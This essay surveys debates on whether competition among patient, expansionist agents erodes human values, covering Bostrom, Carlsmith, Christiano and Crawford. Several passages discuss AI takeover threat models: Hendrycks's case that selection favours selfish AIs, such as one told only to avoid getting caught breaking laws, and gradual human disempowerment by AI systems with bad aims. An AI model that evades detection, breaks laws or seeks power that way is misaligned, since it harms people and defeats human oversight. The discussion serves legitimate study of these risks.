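# Would a future run by patient, expansionist agents destroy or preserve what humans value?

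## The question and the terms it needs

Some people, firms and states plan further ahead than their rivals, save and reinvest more, and extend their reach. Over long periods, they tend to hold a growing share of the world's resources. Economists have studied this tendency for about a century, at first as a problem about saving and interest. More recently, philosophers and researchers on the long-term future have asked whether the things people care about will survive if patient, expansionist agents come to hold most of the world's resources. They give two main answers.

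On one view, selection for such agents removes what people care about. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith described this worry in a July 2025 talk. Power wins competitions, and power is different from goodness, so an agent that gives up some goodness for power is more likely to win. Leisure, beauty and care for the weak all use resources. An agent that drops them can put more into growth, and after enough rounds the agents that kept them hold very little. Carlsmith's extreme case is the "locust", an agent that wants only to grow and to consume resources as fast as it can. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has imagined futures in which a busy economy carries on with nobody left to enjoy it.

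On the other view, patience is neutral or even helpful, because an agent can gather resources now and spend them later on whatever it values. Someone who wants to cure diseases in the year 2300 and someone who wants to build the world's largest statue have the same reasons to save, invest and guard their holdings until they spend them. People with good aims can therefore copy any winning strategy and keep their share of influence, a claim that the AI researcher Paul Christiano named the strategy-stealing assumption. Patience may even give people with good values more influence, since those who care about distant generations have the most reason to wait.

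### The terms

Patience means giving later outcomes nearly the same weight as present ones. A couple who go without holidays for six years to buy a house are patient, because the house counts for almost as much in their plans as it would if they could move in tomorrow. *Theorizing about patience formation* (2001), a paper in *Economics and Philosophy*, treats a person as patient only to the extent that future consequences motivate his actions, so foresight alone is not enough. A smoker who knows what cigarettes will do to his lungs and lights another has foresight but little patience.

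An agent's discount rate measures its patience. It is the yearly percentage by which the agent reduces the value it places on a later outcome, so a patient agent has a low rate. At 1% a year, a benefit thirty years away counts for about 74% as much as the same benefit today, and at 3% it counts for 41%. For a benefit two centuries away, the figures drop to 14% and less than 0.3%.

Official discount rates combine patience with other factors. Under the UK government's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, officials who appraise public projects discount benefits by 3.5% a year, after inflation, over horizons of up to thirty years. The government attributes two percentage points of this to the expectation that people will be richer later and will gain less from each extra pound, and one point to risk. Only the remaining half point reflects patience, because it expresses a preference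 for now over later as such. For very long projects, according to the UK government's *Findings and Recommendations Green Book Discount Rate Review*, analysts also repeat the calculation with that part set to zero, which amounts to complete patience.

Expansion is growth in what an agent controls, such as money, territory, staff or followers. A baker who uses the profits from one shop to open a second is expanding. Selection is any process by which some kinds of agent gain a larger share of population, wealth or power than others. Suppose half the bakers in a town spend their profits on new ovens and the other half spend theirs on boats. Twenty years later, the bakers who bought ovens sell most of the bread, even though no customer chose a baker for being patient.

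Selection on patience requires that people differ in patience. Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, surveyed 80,000 people in 76 countries on patience, trust, altruism and other preferences, and found that people vary even more within countries than between them. How much patience selection favours depends on the process. *Evolution of time preference by natural selection* (1994) proposes that natural selection has already settled how much humans discount the future. Its hypothesis implies a long-run interest rate of ln(2) per generation, about 2% a year, so a benefit loses half its value with each generation of delay. On that account, biology favours a moderate degree of patience, whereas compound interest, as the next example shows, favours ever greater patience.

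The last two terms concern motives. Something has instrumental value when it is worth having as a means to something else, and terminal value when it is worth having, to some agent, for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates one way to tell them apart, which is to keep asking what is good about a thing until the only answer left is that it just is good. If asked why they are saving, the couple will mention the house. If asked why they want the house, they will mention a garden for the children, and then the children's happiness, where most people would stop. The savings and the house are both means. A miser wants money for its own sake, and John Stuart Mill wrote about people who come to desire it in this way.

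The couple are instrumental acquirers, who gather resources to spend on something else they value. The miser is a terminal acquirer, who values gathering or holding resources for its own sake, and a locust is the extreme case of this type. The couple and the miser can look identical for decades because they make the same bank deposits.

"Terminal value" describes what an agent wants, whereas "intrinsic value", as most philosophers use it, describes what is good in a moral sense. Some writers treat the terms as synonyms, as in the EA Forum's *Intrinsic vs. instrumental value*, but the difference matters in cases like a miser's hoard, which has terminal value to him although almost nobody else would say it makes the world better.

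### Why patience gathers wealth

Two savers each start with £100,000 and earn 5% a year. One spends 3% of her wealth every year, so it grows by 2%. The other spends 1%, so hers grows by 4%.

| Years | Spends 3% a year | Spends 1% a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £100,000 | £100,000 | 1 |
| 50 | £269,000 | £711,000 | 2.6 |
| 100 | £724,000 | £5.05 million | 7 |
| 200 | £5.25 million | £255 million | 49 |

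The frugal saver ends up with 98% of their combined wealth, even though she has no better investments and no more talent. She spends less than the other for the first 56 years and more every year after that. By year 200 she spends about sixteen times as much, and the gap between their fortunes is still growing.

The two savers in the example spend as people with discount rates of 1% and 3% would. *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (Frank Ramsey, 1928) works out how someone who discounts the future should spread spending over time. On its rule, the extra satisfaction from the last pound spent should fall each year by the interest rate minus the discount rate. If doubling a budget always adds the same amount of satisfaction, however large the budget, then spending should grow each year by that same difference. With interest at 5%, that is 4% for a saver who discounts at 1% and 2% for one who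 discounts at 3%. For wealth to keep pace with spending, it must grow at the same rate, which leaves 1% and 3% of wealth to spend each year.

Growth theory generalises the result. Ramsey found that in a society of families that live for ever and discount the future at different rates, equilibrium leaves "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". Bliss is his word for the point at which more income adds nothing. Families whose discount rate is below the interest rate save until they reach bliss, and the others run down their capital and borrow until they can barely live. The economist Takashi Hayashi notes that if the interest rate never falls, the wealth of the patient class has no upper limit.

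Several features of real economies weaken this tendency. A third hammer is worth less than the first two to a worker with two hands, so as savers accumulate capital, its return falls and wages rise. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argues that this effect has so far limited the inequality that saving alone can produce, but that it would stop working if AI and robots could fully replace labour. Nearly everything would then go to the rich people who save most and invest for the longest run, unless shocks or heavy taxes on capital intervened. The tendency can also weaken when people keep entering the economy with no wealth, as Bouché and Pakhnin (2025) model in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*. Depending on conditions, either the most patient people in their model own all the capital or the less patient hold some too. Public debt, a tax on wages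 or a subsidy to capital can move the economy from the first outcome to the second.

### What people value

"What humans value" covers happiness, love, beauty, play, knowledge, concern for the weak, and reflection on what is worth wanting. Carlsmith would add consciousness, which several of the others seem to need. People disagree about the list. The philosopher William Frankena drew up a much longer one, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It runs from life and health through friendship and just distribution to adventure and a good reputation. Hedonists would include only pleasure and the absence of pain. G. E. Moore found that incredible, because it implies that a world containing only pleasure is better than one with very slightly less pleasure but also knowledge, love and the enjoyment of beauty. Others would add wilderness and animal species, which Frankena did not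 explicitly include.

These disagreements affect how people judge particular futures. If a galaxy were full of contented minds that knew nothing and loved nobody, a hedonist could call it a great success, but Moore would think that most of what mattered was gone.

Frankena's list also includes power. If power is good for its own sake, a future run by whoever is best at gaining it automatically keeps at least one valued thing. Carlsmith mentions people who talk this way and says he does not like it. Most writers in the debate set this possibility aside and ask how much of the rest survives, so the answer can lie between everything and nothing.

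### Three questions

*Which motives win?* A third saver, a miser who spends nothing, holds about £1.7 billion after 200 years, nearly seven times as much as the frugal saver. A woman who means to found a hospital could also spend nothing for 200 years and would then hold exactly as much as the miser, so his lead over the frugal saver doesn't show that wanting money for its own sake wins. The disagreement is over whether she can match him in practice. She may fall behind because she refuses to lie or steal when he would, has vulnerable people to protect along the way, or stops to think about whether she is doing the right thing.

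*Do the winners ever spend?* Suppose the founder's money would do 5% more good if she waited a year, and she discounts next year's good by only 1%. Waiting is the better choice. If nothing changes, it is also the better choice every year after that, and the hospital never opens. Ramsey's thrifty families can eventually stop saving because he assumed an income beyond which more adds nothing. An agent whose aims have no such ceiling needs some other reason to stop. A locust burns through resources to grow and never uses them for anything else.

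*Is the winning peaceful?* Savers at the same bank don't harm each other, but states that compete for territory may. Carlsmith distinguishes two problems. The first is a wasteful race, such as an arms race that both sides would rather not run. Everyone loses by their own standards, and an agreement could in principle stop it. The second is a locust, an agent that likes the race and would not prefer any agreement on offer. A wasteful race can ruin the future even if every competitor has decent aims, so good motives do not guarantee a peaceful contest.

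The evidence on these questions consists of conceptual arguments, mathematical models, laboratory experiments, surveys, wealth records, and case histories of money that people set aside for later generations. None of it comes from observing the long run directly, and Carlsmith calls even a century of experience with rival political systems "a little underpowered" as a guide to which would win in the end.

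## The argument that competition removes what people value

Bostrom (2004) makes a detailed case for the pessimistic view in *The Future of Human Evolution*. He argues against an attitude he calls Panglossian, after the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide* who believes this is the best of all possible worlds. Evolution has gone from simple replicators to minds, language and reason, and in the past few centuries technology has brought longer lives and far greater wealth. Panglossians conclude that evolution, whether of genes, ideas or machines, will keep moving in a good direction.

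Bostrom thinks life's record of success is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose life died out on 99.9% of the planets where it began, before any creature could wonder about its origins. People on the surviving planets would still look back on an unbroken run of success, so that run is little evidence that life usually does well. Most of the paper, though, rests on the simpler objection that even a reliable trend can reverse. Bostrom leaves aside sudden catastrophes such as nuclear war, assumes that society keeps growing more complex, and asks whether everything people value could still disappear from it.

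### Two futures with little to value

In a scenario Bostrom calls the Mindless Outsourcers, people have learned to scan human brains and run the minds on computers as "uploads". An upload can buy time on a specialist arithmetic module and give up its own ability to do arithmetic. It can do the same with language, and then with decisions about its own life, which it hands to a module that reads its goals and manages its assets. Modules that share a common standard work together more easily and earn more, so the standards spread. Some uploads prefer to do things for themselves, as some people now grow their own vegetables, but they are less efficient and lose out to those that outsource. Eventually, the economy may contain no human-like minds.

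The process might stop short of that. If the modules for mathematics, language and decision-making all have to fit one another, the most efficient unit might be roughly a human mind. Bostrom grants this but sees no reason to count on it, because human minds may be the best design only for brains made of neurons.

He worries that the modules might not be conscious. He would not object to minds running on computers, since a conscious mind on a computer would matter as much to him as any other. People generally treat companies and states as useful things without a welfare of their own, and they close down companies that no longer benefit anyone. A society made up entirely of such things could be enormously productive with nobody to enjoy it. This scenario assumes that unconscious systems can do all the work that conscious ones do, and nobody yet knows whether that is true.

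The other scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, does not depend on that premise. The workers remain conscious, but they spend their lives on repetitive labour that improves the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. Humour, sport, friendship and parenting helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce. Bostrom asks why we should expect them, or anything like them, to keep helping.

### Why recent prosperity is weak evidence

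Bostrom argues that humans live in an evolutionary disequilibrium, meaning that their inherited desires no longer match what would now spread their genes fastest. This is his answer to the objection that people still dance after a very long history of competition. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity. Few men do, because people want sex and want to raise children, and hardly anyone wants descendants in the abstract. If technology and society stayed as they are, Bostrom expects that selection would slowly close the gap between desires and reproductive success, by giving people either a direct wish for descendants or a strong dislike of birth control. Culture might close it sooner. For example, the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposes all birth control, average nine children per woman.

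The disequilibrium also explains why people are rich. Average income has risen for two centuries because the economy has grown faster than the population. Human populations grow slowly because couples can have only about one child a year, and each child takes about 15 years to mature. An upload could copy itself almost instantly, so a population of uploads might double in days. No economy could grow that fast. Settling other planets wouldn't solve the problem, because even expansion at the speed of light adds resources only polynomially, while unchecked copying is exponential. Average income would fall until it barely paid for another copy. The same reasoning applies to AI systems, which, unlike uploads, already exist.

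The need to prove one's quality might also preserve art and wit among future agents, and Bostrom can't rule this out, but he gives reasons to doubt it. Human art and wit may have begun partly as signals that are hard to fake, like the peacock's tail, which only a healthy bird can grow. But much display in nature serves to attract mates, and minds that reproduce by copying have no mates to attract. Future agents may also have easier ways to prove their quality. Lenders already trust bank statements more than Rolex watches, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would make most display pointless. Some displays also have little worth in themselves, as when Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed for rank by publicly destroying great quantities of their own wealth.

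### Losing share and losing everything

Bostrom calls agents that remain conscious and pursue enjoyable activities for their own sake "eudaemonic". Agents that only maximise fitness, meaning how fast their type spreads, might outcompete them. The eudaemonic agents might run out of resources and die out, or they might survive without falling in number while their share of the world's wealth shrinks towards nothing.

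Suppose hobbyists and outsourcers each begin with half the world's wealth. The outsourcers' wealth grows by 5% a year and the hobbyists' by 4%, because the hobbyists spend the difference on doing things for themselves. After 100 years the hobbyists own 28% of the wealth, and after 500 years less than 1%, although their own wealth has by then grown more than 300-million-fold. Bostrom regards even this outcome as a disaster, because the outsourcers have used up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported something meaningful. Someone who cares more about how well the hobbyists live than about how much of value the universe could have held might think the hobbyists had done very well.

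He doubts, in any case, that they would be left in peace. He asks, as an economist would, why people who value enjoyable lives can't invest now and pay for those lives later. After all, nobody today thinks that governments must tax investment so that people remember to enjoy themselves. He gives three answers. First, the more productive agents may rob the others, by force or by getting governments to pass laws in their favour. Second, values may change over very long periods, and every person whose interests or children turn towards pure growth has to be balanced by somebody who turns the other way. Third, people may fail to pay for a future they all want. If a million people hope that playful, conscious beings will exist in the distant future, each can reason that one contribution will make no difference and spend the money on something else.

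All three answers are consistent with saving being a sensible way to pursue good ends. They concern what may happen to the savers or their aims before the money is spent.

### One power at the top

If this is where evolution leads by default, Bostrom sees two ways to change course. The first is to stop fitness-maximising agents from arising, which he thinks is hopeless on its own. Some people alive today would happily copy themselves and give up leisure for an advantage, and others might become willing to as they learned, grew or added new abilities. Preventing every such change might require a static society in which nobody may experiment.

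The other way is for a government to tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic lives. In the example above, an annual levy of half a percent of the outsourcers' wealth, paid to the hobbyists, would let both groups grow at 4.5% and keep their shares equal. The levy would also preserve most of the outsourcing, which is useful to everyone. Bostrom does not want to eliminate agents that are merely useful and harmless.

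The levy does not stop competition from other countries. Suppose a neighbouring country starts out equally rich, contains only outsourcers and has no levy. It grows at 5%, and after 500 years it is about eleven times as wealthy as the country with the levy. Selection now acts on countries rather than individuals. The country with the levy might abandon it well before then because its leaders foresee this outcome. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution permanently, because it alone would have no outside competitors.

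A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance of great powers, or even a moral code that everyone shares and includes its own enforcement. It could interfere very little in daily life. Bostrom says one might also arise unplanned, after a war in which agents of both kinds form shifting alliances. If advanced minds can bind themselves permanently to an alliance, some eudaemonic agents may end up on the winning side with their safety guaranteed. He calls this a costly and risky detour.

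He acknowledges that the remedy might make it easier for an oppressive regime to become global and permanent. Carlsmith discusses this danger at greater length. He warns that people who hope for wise restraint may get tyranny, or the milder vices of guilds and monopolies, with nobody allowed to try anything new. He compares the policy to Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children so that none of them could overthrow him. He also wonders whether it is possible, since the authority would have to foresee internal conflicts and control selection at many levels without ending growth and learning. Still, he thinks the best futures would probably require a good deal of restraint on competition, at least on agents resembling locusts.

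Bostrom sees no strong reason to accept or reject the assumption that these futures are the default, and he wants only to weaken confidence in the optimistic view. His argument for a singleton is also conditional, and he says that what to promote today is a separate question even for someone who accepts it. The paper gives optimists reason to be less sure, but no grounds for putting a number on the risk.

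### The general form, and the version about AI

In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander describes a pattern in which competitors for some prize get a chance to gain an advantage by sacrificing something else they value. Those who take it prosper, and the others copy them or fail. Once everyone has made the sacrifice, their relative positions are about the same as before, but what they sacrificed is gone. His best-known illustration is an island of rats with plenty of food and time for art. When the island fills up, a sect that gives up art to forage leaves more survivors, and after some generations no rat makes art.

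Alexander gives four reasons why the world isn't already like this, going beyond Bostrom's disequilibrium. Spare resources leave room for inefficiency. Human bodies have physical limits, so even a cruel slave owner has to feed his slaves. Firms and politicians have to satisfy customers and voters, and people can coordinate through laws and customs. He expects technology to erode the first three, and he doubts that coordination will improve enough to compensate. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a blog reply, objects that he appears to assume people are completely selfish, and that niceness can win if they are only 95% selfish. The objection has some force, because a little public spirit can be enough to support laws and their enforcement. It is weaker for the crowded island, where a family that makes even modest sacrifices for art still leaves fewer descendants.

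Hendrycks (2023) applies the pattern to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. His premises are that natural selection may come to dominate AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. Selection needs only variation, some resemblance between generations, and differences in how fast variants spread, and he expects AI systems to meet all three conditions. By selfishness he means behaviour that spreads an agent at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends it. In his example, a company that tells its AI not to break the law competes with one that tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI has more options and will sometimes do better. The premise about dominance is weaker, since it fails if developers or governments firmly control which systems people copy. Hendrycks accepts that sufficient coordination could thwart selection, but says it would have to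 be unprecedented.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues from two premises that economies, states and cultures will stop serving human needs, even if no AI is selfish and nobody plans it. The main premise is that these systems serve people fairly well because they depend on people. Workers in the United States have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and they spend it on what they want. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives them a reason to educate people and listen to them. Ideas that ruin their followers tend to die out with them. The other premise is that competition will push firms and governments to replace people with AI, and that those who refuse will lose to those who don't. People might remain comfortable while their share of influence shrinks, or they might no longer be able to afford land and energy. These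 two outcomes closely match Bostrom's two senses of losing.

The premise about dependence is also a reply to a common defence of competition. An audience member at Carlsmith's talk suggested that markets reward goodness, since firms compete to give people what they want. Carlsmith replied that markets serve preferences in proportion to the money behind them, and that unconscious agents could trade factories with one another very efficiently. Kulveit and colleagues explain that the defence has held up so far because most people have had wages to spend.

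*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this paper and a related scenario by Kasirzadeh for assuming that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. Mass unemployment could cut the consumer spending that pays for new AI, or anger voters while they still have power, and the process might then stall or turn into an open crisis.

### Races and conflicts

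These arguments draw on two problems that Carlsmith separates: a wasteful race that the parties could agree to end, and a contest with an agent that likes the race. He is fairly hopeful about the first, partly because better technology may make coordination easier. In the second, people with good values may be at an inherent disadvantage, and they can only prevent such agents from arising or limit their growth.

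Alexander relies mainly on races, such as arms build-ups, pollution and families taking second jobs to outbid one another for houses. These leave everybody worse off, and everybody would accept a binding rule to stop them. His example of the rats is less clearly a race. The first generation all love art and would sign a pact to limit their numbers. But later generations descend from the rats that foraged instead of making art, and if they no longer care about art, they have no reason to bring it back. Carlsmith complains that the essay does not adequately separate races from this loss of values. As a cure, the essay suggests a benevolent "Gardener" with power over everything, which is far more than an ordinary race requires.

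Bostrom relies mostly on inherent disadvantage. His fitness-maximisers gain from the outcome and would not vote to protect play, so the coordination he calls for means eudaemonic agents setting and enforcing rules for everyone. But some parts of his argument describe races. The million people who each leave the far future to somebody else would gladly accept a compulsory contribution. Uploads that sell off their abilities one at a time, and end up as something they never wanted to be, would also gladly accept a binding rule. Even the fitness-maximisers might agree to a truce, since war uses up their resources too, but they would not agree to stop growing.

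Hendrycks argues that the problem changes over time. Companies and countries that cut corners on safety may all prefer that nobody did, so an agreement could be enough while they still control their AI systems. Once selfish AI agents hold real power, they become parties too, and they benefit from the results of the corner-cutting. An agreement that would have worked earlier may then fail.

*Gradual Disempowerment* also combines the two. Managers who replace their staff because their rivals have done so are in a race, but not everyone in it would want to leave, since investors who own the machines may be delighted with the result. These pressures also make it harder for people to agree, because companies that grow rich from AI can use the money to influence politics and public opinion. And if people end up bidding against machines for land and energy, their need for food and shelter puts them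 at an inherent disadvantage. Carlsmith thinks the fear behind such papers is best understood in this second way, as a worry that good values are themselves a competitive disadvantage, even when AI systems do exactly what their owners intend.

### Whether to stop it

The economist Robin Hanson accepts much of this mechanism but rejects the remedy. In *On Evolved Values*, he predicts that our descendants, biological or artificial, will come to know directly that they value having more descendants. Evolution has so far left people with a mix of habits and desires that only roughly serve that goal. He thinks a simple, explicit goal would work better in varied and changing environments.

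His argument also applies to the singleton. If a world government decided who may reproduce, selection would favour those who were best at gaining influence over it. Rules change which strategies work, but the winners still value reproduction. Bostrom partly answers this, because his singleton would regulate its own population closely enough to prevent internal challenges. Hanson thinks the only real escape is to stop evolution or slow it drastically. That would take a strong government over the whole civilisation, would work only until the civilisation met expanding aliens, and would risk a slow decay. He thinks these drawbacks outweigh the benefits.

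Hanson calls his prediction one of the most disturbing he knows, although he has long been used to the idea that distant descendants will be strange. He doesn't claim that whatever wins deserves to win. Bostrom rejects that view with the example of a plague that kills every mammal, which would not be better just because it proved fitter. In a note added to the post, Hanson allows that there may be stable arrangements in which agents that maximise reproduction also happen to maximise other things people value. He thinks the conditions for such an arrangement would be hard to maintain for long, and that the arrangement itself might drift towards other values.

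## The argument that patience keeps values intact

Hanson expects selection to leave descendants who care mainly about having more descendants. Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, considers the same pressure and expects the future to be much more altruistic than the present. He thinks that people who predict a slide into cutthroat competition have misunderstood what selection rewards. His argument has four steps:

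1. Anyone who cares about the future, whatever they want from it, has reason to survive, gather resources and defend them.
2. Selection therefore does not favour selfish people over generous ones. It favours people who care about distant outcomes over people who don't.
3. What people want for the distant future resembles the moral views they profess.
4. So, as patient people gain influence, the future becomes more altruistic.

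Suppose one woman wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of herself. The first would be foolish to start by making people happy while her rival's descendants took every habitable planet. She will settle planets too, or organise others to stop the expansion, and make people happy once her share is safe.

On this argument, winners differ from losers in how much they care about later outcomes. Patient investors end up with more wealth, and people who care about the future may have more children as a way to influence it. In politics, those who care how their country will be governed in a hundred years will use their influence for that, while others use theirs to win this year's vote. Christiano infers that those who care today about what happens in a thousand years will have the most influence then. He allows that various things could block this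 selection, perhaps indefinitely, but still considers his conclusion one of the most solid predictions anyone can make about an uncertain future.

The moderate discount rate in *Evolution of time preference by natural selection* seems to contradict him, but it may apply only to creatures that reproduce sexually. The rate halves the value of a benefit with each generation, which is roughly what one would expect when children carry half of each parent's genes. A parent who could make exact copies of herself would not have that reason to discount what they receive, and selection might then push patience much further.

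### Why history looks different

If patient agents outcompete others, far-sighted altruists should already be everywhere. Christiano gives two reasons why they aren't. The first is that animals act on drives such as hunger and fear rather than planning towards a distant goal, so the animals that multiply are those whose drives happen to make them multiply. A squirrel that cared about the welfare of all squirrels could not work out that it should first acquire a large territory. He sees something similar in human organisations, where those that value expansion for its own sake expand aggressively, while those that value it as a means struggle to expand without compromising their aims.

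The second reason is that reproduction copies values badly. Parents who hope for generous children get children with values of their own. A founder who wants her foundation to last has to hire staff, whose values resemble those of everyone else in the job market and slowly replace hers. Selection can only act on traits that pass reliably from one generation to the next, so generosity and long-range planning have had little chance to build up.

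Both obstacles could disappear if people build AI systems that plan towards distant goals and pass those goals on unchanged. Selection would then not favor some of these systems over others because of their values. Bostrom's warning also involves exact copying, because it lets the minds most willing to copy themselves multiply without limit. Which effect dominates depends on whether generous minds multiply as fast as ruthless ones.

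One reader of the post objected that Christiano was also assuming that people will build these systems before much more evolution takes place, that they will give them altruistic values, and that the systems will be able to compete. Christiano conceded that he had not dealt with the transition to machine intelligence, during which values could change in important ways. He expected people to handle it, with a probability above 50% but not as high as 90%, mainly because they all want the same outcome. The reader also worried that systems with stable goals might be less efficient than messier designs. Christiano thought that a competitor unable to reason about the future could win in the long run only through an irreversible victory, such as killing everyone else.

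### What people want for the distant future

The third step is a claim about people as they are now, and Christiano supports it with four observations:

- When people think about the distant future, they tend to reach judgements that others would praise, even when nobody will hold them to account.
- Most people want to act on carefully considered values and dislike attempts to fix hasty ones for ever.
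- He sympathises with very many people's hopes for the future, including some that differ a lot from his own.
- People who care most about their own nation or family still tend to accept limits of fairness. A wish for Norwegians to flourish is also fairly close to a wish for people to flourish.

He says he draws mostly on academics and intellectuals, who may not be typical. He guesses that, if people bargain successfully, a future shaped by a mixture of humanity's long-term preferences would be perhaps a tenth as good, by his own values, as one shaped by his values alone, and probably more than a thousandth as good.

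This step matters so much to Christiano because he doubts that self-interest would produce much value. He thinks a world with twice as many happy people is twice as good. Selfish people may build themselves a pleasant world, but they have little reason to create many new people or to make sure those people enjoy their lives. They might leave most resources to machines that experience nothing, which is close to Bostrom's Mindless Outsourcers. He suspects altruists would produce most of the future's value even if they controlled only 1% of the resources.

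Christiano's observations mostly concern what people say and endorse, but selection for patience increases the influence of those who save for the distant future, who are not necessarily the people who speak well of it. If the few who devote their lives to the distant future are unusual, we can't learn much about what patient agents will want from everyone else's opinions.

### Copying a rival's strategy

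Christiano's first step is that generous and selfish people have the same reason to gather resources, which leaves open whether they will be equally good at it. He addressed this question in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), which is about people competing with AI systems that have bad aims. The assumption is that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people of similar size has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of "flexible influence", meaning influence they can later use for whatever they want.

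The name "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. In some board games, an extra move can never hurt. If the second player had a winning strategy in such a game, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy. Both players would win, which is impossible, so the second player has no winning strategy.

To see how the assumption protects good values, suppose AI systems with bad aims control a tenth of the world's resources and people control the rest. People could divide into nine groups, each with as many resources as the AI systems, and every group could copy what the AI systems do. If this worked as well for the groups as for the AI systems, people would keep 90% of the total influence.

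Christiano meant the assumption as a premise for arguments, such as an explanation of why a proposed design for safe AI would lead to an acceptable outcome, and did not claim that it holds. It requires that people have AI systems that know as much as hostile ones do about which resources will be useful later, that they stay in control of whatever those systems acquire, and that they do not hand their resources to an AI with bad aims because it seemed like a good idea at the time. He was particularly concerned about that last mistake and said it probably belonged in the post as another way for the assumption to fail.

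The assumption also protects only the part of people's preferences that concerns the long term. Suppose people in the example spend nine-tenths of what they own on their own lives and save the rest, while the AI saves everything. People are then left with 9% of the world's original resources and the AI with 10%, so people's share of future influence falls from 90% to 47%. Christiano regarded this as a one-time loss that would not change how the two sides compete afterwards.

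Wei Dai, who commented on the post, thought this was too glib. People might realise after more reflection that they should have saved far more, and even a one-time loss could then mean losing much of the universe's potential value. He also argued that because people make mistakes, an AI that respects its owner's mistaken wishes will do worse than one that simply pursues what the owner would want on reflection, and that people may not understand a complicated strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano replied that he had broad instructions in mind. Instead of telling the AI to start a car company, an owner would tell it to make money and to make sure that she stayed in control of the company and its profits. This answers the objection about business mistakes, but it still relies on the AI to judge correctly what staying in control requires.

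### A model with fanatics

Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, tests the 2013 argument with a model of how groups gain and lose share. "Aligned longtermists" care strongly about the future and roughly share Christiano's values. "Shorttermists" do not care much about the future. The model uses the replicator equation, which biologists and game theorists use to describe how the mix of types in a population changes:

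$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(f_i - \bar{f}), \qquad \bar{f} = \sum_j x_j f_j$$

Here $x_i$ is group $i$'s share of the population and $f_i$ is its propagation rate, meaning how fast it spreads through births or by winning converts. The average rate, weighted by population share, is $\bar{f}$. A group's share rises while its rate is above average and falls while it is below.

With only these two groups, the result supports Christiano's argument. If the aligned longtermists always spread faster, their share approaches 100%, however small it was at first. Starting from 1% with a rate 50% higher than the shorttermists', they reach about 11% after five steps and 60% after ten. A step can be a year or a decade, depending on how quickly one thinks values spread. Crawford says that a 10% advantage would take them from 1% to 5% in seven steps, but his equation gives only 2% after seven steps and 5% after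 between sixteen and seventeen. If a step is a decade, reaching 5% would take about 165 years instead of 70.

Crawford then adds fanatics, who also care strongly about the future but have aims that Christiano would reject. His examples include religious extremists, Nazis and Maoists. The aligned longtermists begin with 1% of the population and a rate of 1.5, the fanatics with 0.2% and a rate of 1.8, and the shorttermists with the remaining 98.8% and a rate of 1. Solving the equation gives these shares:

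| Step | Aligned longtermists | Fanatics | Shorttermists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.2% | 98.8% |
| 5 | 10% | 9% | 81% |
| 8.4 | 20.1% | 50% | 30% |
| 10 | 18% | 71% | 12% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 98.8% | under 0.01% |

The aligned share peaks at just over 20% and then falls, while the fanatics' share keeps growing. Selection for patience works as Christiano says, since the shorttermists almost disappear. But it doesn't favor the aligned over the fanatics, who also care about the future, and the fanatics grow faster and eventually take nearly everything.

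Under the strategy-stealing assumption, the aligned longtermists can spread as fast as the fanatics. If they matched the fanatics' rate of 1.8 from the start, they would always outnumber them five to one and end up with 83% of the population. If they matched it only from step 8.4, when their share would otherwise peak, they would end up with 29%. So the dispute between Christiano and Crawford is largely about whether, and how soon, people with good aims can copy fast-growing rivals.

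Crawford admits that a fanatical group is unlikely to spread faster than aligned longtermists forever, but he thinks it equally unlikely that aligned longtermists would always outpace every fanatical group. In an appendix, he gives aligned longtermists 5% of the population and a steady growth rate of 1.5. Ten fanatical groups split the rest equally and take turns surging at a rate of 2, growing at 0.8 otherwise. Some fanatical group is always growing faster than the aligned longtermists, but each averages only 0.92, and after one full round of surges the aligned longtermists have about 95% of the population. Brief fanatical surges can therefore be harmless, as long as no group seizes permanent control during its surge.

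He considers two reasons why decent values might spread faster. Careful, impartial concern for everyone has a natural appeal, and people who hold such values are currently closer to the forefront of technology. He replies that careful thought loses its appeal in frightening times, when fanatics can offer a simple story and a strong sense of belonging, and that fanatics can learn to use new technology and would hesitate less to use it in extreme ways. He gives no estimate of the actual rates because he thinks nobody has a principled way to make one, so his model shows how the optimistic argument could fail but not how likely that is.

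### Other ways for patience to fail

Crawford raises three more objections. The first is that some people have more influence than others, so a group can matter more than its size would imply. Aligned longtermists may have better judgement and be more willing to compromise, but fanatics may be more willing to seize power and silence opponents, which could let even a small group do great damage. Christiano's first step already contains the best reply, that people who feel threatened by an expanding rival can join forces to stop it. Groups that compromise should find this easier. The Nazis, one of Crawford's examples of rapid growth, lost to such a coalition in 1945, after a war that killed tens of millions of people.

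The second objection is that someone who cares about the whole future will be slow to lock anything in, meaning to fix the direction of the future permanently. She has more reason to fear irreversible mistakes, and she may also be unsure which values she would hold after more thought. Someone with short-term aims may have no such worries. Crawford's example is Donald Trump, whom he describes as probably a shorttermist and whose withdrawal of the United States from the Paris climate agreement could have had large long-term effects.

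A cautious altruist can answer that she can build up wealth for a century without locking anything in, while she decides what to do with it. This works only if nobody else makes an irreversible choice in the meantime, and Christiano himself named an irreversible victory as the way a short-sighted competitor could win.

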